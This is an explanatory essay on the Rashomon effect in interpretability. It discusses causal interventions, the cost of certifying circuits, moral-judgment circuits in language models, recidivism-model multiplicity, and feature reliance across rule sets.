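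Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that a swap along one direction can create an "illusion" by activating a normally dormant pathway. Wu, Geiger and colleagues defended causal methods in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), answering that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their interventions. Méloux and colleagues read the reply as also appealing to usefulness, since the disputed explanations still allow people to predict and manipulate the network.

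Wu and colleagues give good reasons not to dismiss a match merely because it fits the definition of an illusion. But the claim that a network uses A is about how it judges ordinary cases, and showing that A's intermediate result can control the network isn't enough to establish that claim. The removal test checks it more directly.

### The cost of certifying a claim

Even a sound intervention needs to be repeated on many cases. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) calculate how many cases are needed to test claims such as "some set of at most two units carries the answer". A set of units carries the answer if replacing its activations with those from a source input makes the network give the source's answer in more than a chosen share of cases, for example 90%.

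He and colleagues trained 30 small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to report whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. Each network had only six hidden units, so they could calculate the success rate of every possible set of units. All 30 networks were 100% accurate, but the smallest set that carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

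He and colleagues found similar differences in language models that had to finish a sentence with the right name. For example, if Mary and John go shopping and John hands somebody a drink, the sentence should end with "Mary". The researchers compared OpenAI's GPT-2 small with five sister models that had the same design and differed from one another only in their random seeds. All six were at least 98.9% accurate, but GPT-2 small needed three attention heads, the components that move information between words, while each sister model needed two. When the researchers raised the required success rate to 95%, some sister models needed two heads and others needed three.

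These results are strong evidence that equally accurate networks can differ internally. They don't show that the networks use different rules, because one network might use three units to do what another does with two.

The cost of certifying a claim depends on how hard it is to distinguish the actual network from the most similar one for which the claim would be false. Let D be the average evidence that each experiment provides against that alternative, using the best mix of experiments. To keep the probability of certifying a false claim below α, one needs on average at least

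ln(1/α) / D

experiments. With α at 5% and a required success rate of 90%, a set of units that succeeds 95% of the time takes at least 180 experiments. A set that succeeds 91% of the time takes at least 5,200. When the gap is small, halving it roughly quadruples the cost. He and colleagues' own procedure needed between 3.5 and 19 times the minimum in their circuit tests.

Researchers more often test candidate circuits on a batch of prompts and treat the measured success rates as the true rates. He and colleagues tried this method on claims that were false by half a percentage point. It accepted the false claim 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

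If D is zero, no number of experiments is enough. Anyone who has only a network's verdicts and wants to know whether it uses A or B is in this position, but access to the network's internals can change that. He and his colleagues built two systems, one with feedback loops and one without, that had identical inputs and outputs at a given delay. No number of tests on those inputs and outputs could tell the systems apart, but recording a single internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

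Showing that a set of attention heads is enough for a task takes much less computation than showing that no smaller set is. In seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, He and colleagues certified 220 of 223 claims that a few heads were enough for a task, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each claim. Showing that no single head in a model was enough took about 1,000 interventions, and showing that no pair was enough took 100,000 to 300,000.

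### Taxi drivers that behave identically

Networks sometimes behave identically only because nobody has tested them in a situation where they differ. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained 100 networks to drive a simulated taxi that had to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. The networks all learned from the same expert and differed only in their random seeds. A program then worked out every situation each network could reach. This showed that 82 of the networks behaved identically and always completed all five jobs.

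Gross and colleagues measured how much a small change in each input affected a network's output, and used this to rank the features the network relied on. The rankings differed, though often only slightly. In the 21 networks whose rankings they list, the same feature always comes first, and fuel comes second or third.

They then gave more jobs to five networks that had behaved identically but had different rankings. With seven jobs, one network always finished, one finished 94% of the time, one finished 18% of the time, and two never finished. The networks were therefore like rule sets A and C, which differ on cases missing from the sample, rather than A and B, which agree everywhere. The experiment is good evidence that networks that behave identically under one set of conditions may behave differently under another. But it doesn't show that the rankings predicted which networks would fail,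 because all five had different rankings, so there was no group with matching rankings for comparison.

### Inside models that make moral judgments

Goel and colleagues' network is small enough for similar experiments. To find where it forms its biases, they scored each attention head by how much its attention varied and how closely that variation tracked a given bias. Scores for the bias against criminals were highest in the first layer, and scores for the preference for humans over animals were highest in the second. These scores are correlations, so they suggest where to intervene but don't show that the heads cause the biases.

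Goel and colleagues also ran a causal test. They extracted a value for each type of character from the network's choices and added up the values on each side of a dilemma. The network chose the side with the higher total in 92.1% of test cases, which is the fidelity of this weighted sum. They then found 45 of the 256 units in the second layer that indicated which side had the higher total. Removing these units reduced the agreement between the network and the sum by about 1.2 percentage points, while removing equally large random groups had almost no effect.

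This is evidence that the 45 units matter, but they account for little of the network's agreement with the weighted sum. Always choosing the more common answer would match the sum 77.7% of the time, so the drop is only about 8% of the network's advantage over that baseline. The comparison with random groups tests whether the location matters, but it doesn't test a rival rule. Another rule set with 92.1% fidelity could disagree with the weighted sum on up to 15.8% of cases, and the same units might track its verdicts just as well. One obvious rival is a sum with a separate principle favouring humans over animals, like the one in Agrawal and colleagues' model. A fair test would use dilemmas on which the two sums disagree.

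Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, recorded which units were most active while the model answered 54 moral prompts. They used machine-written descriptions to identify the units related to ethics. These made up about 5% of the recorded units in every group of prompts, but the highest-ranked one was typically third in trolley problems and ninth in the other prompts. Some of the highest-ranked units related to the setting rather than to ethics, such as the mechanism that diverts the trolley.

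Dasdan and colleagues suggest that the wording of a prompt may select the frame in which the model answers, but they also list four other explanations. The units might simply respond to words in the prompt, or the model might need knowledge of the setting to judge the case. The model might also be counting lives, or have learned to be cautious about comparing groups of people. They changed nothing inside the model, so they couldn't test any of these explanations, though they describe experiments that could. They also warn that ethics could play a large part in the model's judgments even if few units have descriptions that mention it.

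In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) tested rival explanations of what model components respond to, using 14 language models. A component that changes how a model completes "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" could be responding to moral content, to judgments of conduct in general or to the word "morally". To distinguish these possibilities, they wrote pairs of phrases that differed in only a few words. Some pairs differed morally, such as comforting and mocking a crying child, and others differed in prudence, manners, taste or the quality of evidence. They then swapped the output of one attention head at a time between the two versions and measured each head's share of the total effect.

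The experiment tested the ten heads in each model that had looked most moral in an earlier search. On average, these heads' share of the effect was the same for moral pairs as for the other normative pairs (a ratio of 1.00, with a margin of about 0.08 either way). Without the word "morally", the ratio was 0.90, and the heads still had much more effect than random ones, which is evidence that they don't respond only to that word. Removing the heads weakened both moral and other normative judgments by about a fifth to a quarter.

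This is strong evidence against the claim that these heads are specifically moral. It also shows how much that conclusion depends on testing a rival explanation. In one model, an earlier comparison of moral and neutral prompts had found that 442 of 512 heads had a significantly larger effect on the moral prompts. But the rival explanations in Liga and colleagues' work concern what the heads respond to, not which rule the model uses. A model that used rule A and a model that used rule D, which condemns all harm, could both pass their judgments through the same general-purpose heads.

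### Rule sets that an intervention can rule out

None of these moral studies compares two explicit rule sets by the different swap results they predict. A clear result from such a comparison of A and B could show that a particular group of units doesn't carry A's intermediate result, even though A gives the right verdict on every case. Interventions could also count against the hypothesis that the network memorised each verdict separately, for example if changing one group of units reversed the verdicts on several deception cases together.

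Ruling out A for the whole network is harder because a researcher would have to show that no group of units carries A's intermediate result, which is the more demanding kind of claim in He and colleagues' study. The conclusion would also apply only to the kinds of units or directions the researcher searched, since some sufficiently complicated combination would always match. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers making causal claims should disclose such assumptions, including the assumption that a circuit contains every relevant pathway.

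Swaps cannot distinguish between some rival rule sets. The weighted sum from the earlier example can start by subtracting harm from consent, which gives −1, 0 or 1, and then take deception into account. An honest act is wrong only when the result is −1, which happens exactly when there is harm without consent. Swapping this number between any two cases therefore has the same effect on the verdict as swapping A's yes-or-no answer about harm without consent. Weakening the network's deception signal might distinguish the two rule sets, but only if the network represents deception as a quantity that varies in size.

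## Whether a rule set chosen from many is arbitrary

When several rule sets pass the available tests, critics may call a researcher's choice to publish one of them arbitrary. They may mean that the researcher had no reason for the choice, that the same evidence supports another rule set equally well, that no fact about the network makes one rule set right and the others wrong, or that the chosen rule set works badly for the researcher's purpose. Depending on the meaning they use, some writers call any choice from a Rashomon set arbitrary, while others say that none of its members can be arbitrary.

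### Four meanings of "arbitrary"

Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, call a choice arbitrary when nobody considered it, perhaps because nobody knew there was a choice to make. They contrast this with a random choice, which someone deliberately leaves to chance. By their standard, a researcher who runs an extraction program once and reports the output has chosen arbitrarily, while one who lists the alternative rule sets and picks the shortest has not. This kind of arbitrariness is easy to avoid because even a poor reason for the choice is enough.

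A developer can have a reason for a choice even if the same evidence would support a different one. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, a review of 80 papers, describe the models in a Rashomon set as practically indistinguishable, so they think choosing one over another is arbitrary. They also use "arbitrary" more narrowly, for choices whose effect is unclear until after training, such as a random seed. They distinguish these from intentional choices, which developers make because they understand the effects, and conventional ones, which developers make out of habit or convenience. Craven and Shavlik's limit of 15 questions per tree was intentional, because it kept the trees readable. Using a tree only because the software produces trees would be conventional.

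Asking the network about consented deception can provide a reason to choose between rule sets A and C, but no question to the network can provide one for choosing between A and B. Black and colleagues' technical definition of multiplicity excludes pairs like A and B because it requires two models to differ on some possible input. But they also describe multiplicity as a difference in how models reach their predictions, and A and B could differ in that way. In one of their examples, two credit-scoring models make the same prediction for every applicant in the data, but the explanations for one cite gender and those for the other cite income and tax payments.

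Even when two rule sets are interchangeable, a fact about the network may favour one of them. If the network has a separate mechanism for consent, that favours B, even if a researcher who sees only verdicts can't discover it. But if the question is only which verdicts the network gives, there is no such fact to discover, and the choice between A and B is a matter of notation.

Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Multiplicity*, follow Creel and Hellman, who consider a model arbitrary if it doesn't serve the decision-maker's purposes. Jain and colleagues conclude that no member of a Rashomon set can be arbitrary, though relying on a single one may still be unfair. Their conclusion holds only if the loss measures what the decision-maker wants. They give a reason to doubt this themselves, arguing that a model with nearly the lowest training loss may not choose well when there are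 only a few places to fill. Similarly, D's fidelity of 99% is good enough for predicting verdicts on cases like those in the sample, but not for learning how the network judges boxing. And fidelity alone can't show that a rule set serves the purpose of finding the rules a network uses.

Black and colleagues also disagree with Creel and Hellman about when arbitrariness matters. They think an applicant who is refused a loan can reasonably ask why the lender didn't use an equally accurate model that would have approved the loan. According to Black and colleagues, Creel and Hellman see a problem only when the same algorithm excludes a person everywhere. This dispute is about models that make decisions. An extracted rule set usually only describes such a model, so a poor choice of rule set misinforms people about their verdicts but doesn't change those verdicts, unless someone starts using the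 rules in place of the network.

### How often the choice changes a verdict

Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, measured how the choice of model affects individuals. They studied RisCanvi, a program that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate a prisoner's risk of reoffending. From records of about 17,500 releases, they built scoring systems that add up whole-number points for 43 features, such as education and age at first offence. Their search produced 78 models with similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between groups.

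The points for many features varied widely from model to model. Yet nearly 70% of the 1,881 people released in 2019 got the same prediction from all 78 models, and two models picked at random gave a person the same prediction 91% of the time. For the other 30% or so of people, two random models gave different predictions roughly three times in ten. Most of these people had scores near the cut-off.

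This is far more agreement than accuracy alone guarantees. If r of K models are wrong about a person, then r(K − r) pairs of models disagree about that person, so total disagreement is greatest when the errors fall evenly across people. Singh and Castillo prove that K models with an average error of L must agree, on average, at least

1 − 2L(1 − L) × K / (K − 1)

of the time, apart from a small rounding term. For 78 models that are each 65% accurate, about what the scoring systems achieved on the 2019 releases, this guarantees only 54%. The real models agreed more because they tended to be wrong about the same people.

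The study is good evidence that very different rules can give similar verdicts. It is weaker evidence about the whole Rashomon set, because the search kept at most ten models from each of ten starting points. Adding more models could only lower the 70% figure. Singh and Castillo also required that a worse value on any feature never reduce the risk score, which may have made the models more alike. Earlier studies of other datasets, including COMPAS, often found much more disagreement.

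For the disputed cases, Singh and Castillo propose giving each person the lowest score any of the models produces. This policy was 71% accurate. It wrongly flagged 28% of the people who didn't reoffend, compared with 43% for the ordinary scoring systems, but it missed 31% of those who did, compared with 17%. They defend it partly by the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. That principle is a moral reason for a decision, but it would be a poor guide to what a network does. Taking the most lenient verdict from A, B, C and D in each case gives the same verdicts as C, and these differ from the network's whenever there is consented deception.

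### Reasons for choosing one rule set

Deliberately picking a rule set at random would often give a bad one. In *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) prove that a Rashomon set grows very quickly with the tolerance, and that with enough data its average member has as much error as the tolerance allows. If a network has judged 100 distinct cases, there are 101 ways to assign verdicts that disagree with it on at most one case, and about 79 million that disagree on at most five. About 95% of the latter disagree on exactly five, so a random pick would usually be among the worst. Dai and colleagues allow any assignment of verdicts, and a collection of short rules may be less concentrated at the maximum error. They also found that searching the set for a fair model gives a much fairer one than picking at random, which is another argument against a random pick.

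People often choose a rule set because it is simple. Simple rules are easier to remember and check, but D is the simplest of the four rule sets and is wrong about a punch in a boxing match. Simplicity also depends on notation, since "follow the majority" can be written as one short instruction but requires an enormous decision tree. Unless there is reason to believe that training tends to produce networks that are simple in the same notation as the rules, simplicity makes a rule set more useful but no more likely to be true of the network.

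A rule set that people find morally plausible is a reasonable first guess at the rules a network uses, because a network that learned from human judgments and matches them on known cases may well match them on new ones too. But one purpose of extracting rules is to discover where a network departs from human judgment, and choosing the most plausible rules would tend to hide those departures. Someone who wants a network to look good can also choose the most flattering of many faithful rule sets. Plausibility is a better reason to follow a rule set than to believe that a network uses it.

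Testing the rule sets on new cases gives direct evidence about the network's verdicts and makes the surviving rules more useful for prediction. Causal tests inside the network give evidence about how it reaches those verdicts, and therefore about whether it uses A or B. Whether it uses A or B could matter a good deal to someone who plans to retrain the network or wants to know how it might fail, but not to someone who only wants to predict its verdicts.

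### What all good models share

A researcher can also decline to choose and report only what the good models have in common. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) propose this for feature rankings in *Partial Order in Chaos*. They trained five neural networks on artificial data in which two variables played exactly symmetrical roles. In the case they examined, four networks relied more on the second variable, so averaging the results ranked it higher. The fifth network, which had the second-lowest test error, relied more on the first. Their method reports a ranking only if every good model supports it, so it leaves these two variables unranked relative to each other but still places both above the other two.

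For the importance of a single variable, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici introduced model class reliance in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*. They first measure how much one model g relies on a variable by scrambling its values across cases:

reliance of g = loss with the variable scrambled / ordinary loss

A reliance of 1 means the model does just as well without the information, and a reliance of 2 means its loss doubles without it. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance in the Rashomon set, like the range Xin and colleagues calculated for decision trees.

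Fisher and colleagues applied the idea to the commercial program COMPAS, which gave risk scores to the defendants in the dataset of the same name. They couldn't examine the program, so they fitted models to imitate its scores for 3,373 defendants in Florida. Among the good imitations, reliance on race and sex ranged from 1.00 to 1.56, and reliance on age, number of previous offences and type of charge ranged from 1.77 to 3.61. So every good imitation relied substantially on the second group of variables, and some did not rely on race and sex. To apply these findings to COMPAS itself, they had to assume that, for each group, at least one good imitation relied on it as much as the program did.

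All four rule sets, A to D, use harm and deception, and three use consent. The table shows how much each rule set relies on each feature if all eight cases are equally common. A and B never disagree with the network, so the ratio would require dividing by zero. The table therefore uses the difference between the two losses, a version of the measure that Fisher and colleagues also discuss. This difference is the rise in disagreement with the network, in percentage points.

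| Scrambled feature | A and B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Consent | 12.5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| Deception | 37.5 | 12.5 | 25 |

The ranges are 12.5 to 37.5 for deception, 0 to 12.5 for consent and 12.5 to 12.5 for harm. A and C rely on consent equally, but consent excuses only harm under A and both harm and deception under C, so the same feature can have different effects in different models.

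### How the shared part depends on the analyst

One objection is that the analyst, by setting the tolerance, decides which models have to agree. In this example, D disagrees with the network on 12.5% of cases and C on 25%. A tolerance of 25 points admits all four rule sets. Any tolerance below 12.5 points leaves only A and B, and consent then becomes essential.

The shared part also depends on which rules the analyst considers. A fifth rule, "wrong if there is deception; otherwise permitted", matches the network in seven of the eight cases, as many as D does, without using harm. If the analyst adds it to the other four, harm is no longer common to all the rules. Deception is more likely to remain shared, because no rule that ignores it can match the network in more than five of the eight cases. Widening the class of rules or loosening the tolerance can only shrink what the good models share,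 so agreement that survives both is the most convincing.

Fisher and colleagues' simulations show that an unsuitable model class can bias results. They used linear models to estimate how much an increasingly curved function relied on each of two variables. Their intervals contained the true value at least 95% of the time when the curvature was moderate or less, but coverage fell below 95% when it was stronger. More data generally made the problem worse, because the intervals narrowed around a biased estimate.

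Requiring agreement on single features can also miss something the models share. If harm and lack of consent nearly always occur together in a sample, some good rule sets may use one and some the other. Every rule set would then rely on at least one of the two, but neither feature would appear in all of them. Measuring reliance on the two as a group, as Fisher and colleagues did with race and sex, would reveal this shared reliance.

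The range can also change with the sample. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023), in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, repeatedly drew random samples from one artificial dataset of 124 cases. The number of good models varied from ten to more than 10,000. In one sample, reliance on a certain variable ran from −0.1 to 0.33, where zero means no reliance, so some good models didn't need the variable, while in another it ran from 0.33 to 0.36, so every good model relied on it. They therefore calculate, for each sample, the share of good models whose reliance is below any given level, and average these shares over all the samples. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) recommends this method because replacing even one observation can change a variable's measured importance.

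Unrecorded features are harder to deal with. In *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2025) examined data on loan applicants. The percentage of an applicant's credit accounts with a balance looked important when it was the only feature in the models, but the range of its estimated importance included zero once they added others. Their method widens the Rashomon set to allow for features nobody recorded, but the analyst has to supply a limit on the error those features could cause. Rules that mention only harm, consent and deception would need a similar allowance if the network read whole descriptions of acts.

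Even an imperfect consensus can be much better than trusting one model, as Arslan and colleagues found when they ranked features using the best 100 trees instead of the single best. But a researcher who can query the network often doesn't need a consensus to show that a feature matters. They can submit two descriptions of the same honest, harmful act, one with consent and one without, and see whether the verdict changes. Model class reliance is more useful for people's past judgments, or for a program like COMPAS that outsiders can't run.

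### Matching claims to evidence

Whether the Rashomon effect undermines an extracted rule set depends on what the researcher claims for it.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Does an equally good rival undermine it? |
|---|---|---|
| "These rules predict the network" | High fidelity on new cases of the kind people want to predict | No |
| "The network is sensitive to consent" | Different verdicts on two cases that differ only in consent | No |
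| "The verdicts can be codified" | One short rule set that reproduces the verdicts on all the cases the claim covers | No |
| "This is the codification it uses" | The same match with the verdicts, and tests inside the network that exclude the rivals | Yes, until a test excludes it |

D is good enough for the claim about prediction if the new cases resemble the sample. The claim about consent needs more care when the network's input is ordinary prose, because adding a sentence about consent also changes the wording. A researcher would have to try several wordings, along with changes of similar length unrelated to consent. The researcher also can't tell from a single pair of cases how often consent matters, or whether it excuses deception as well as harm.

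Either A or B is enough to support the claim that the network's verdicts can be codified. To claim the same of human moral judgments, a researcher would need to compare the rules with people's answers rather than the network's.

To claim that the network uses A, a researcher needs tests that exclude every serious rival. If the tests exclude B but not the weighted sum, the researcher can say that the network doesn't use B, but not yet that it uses A.
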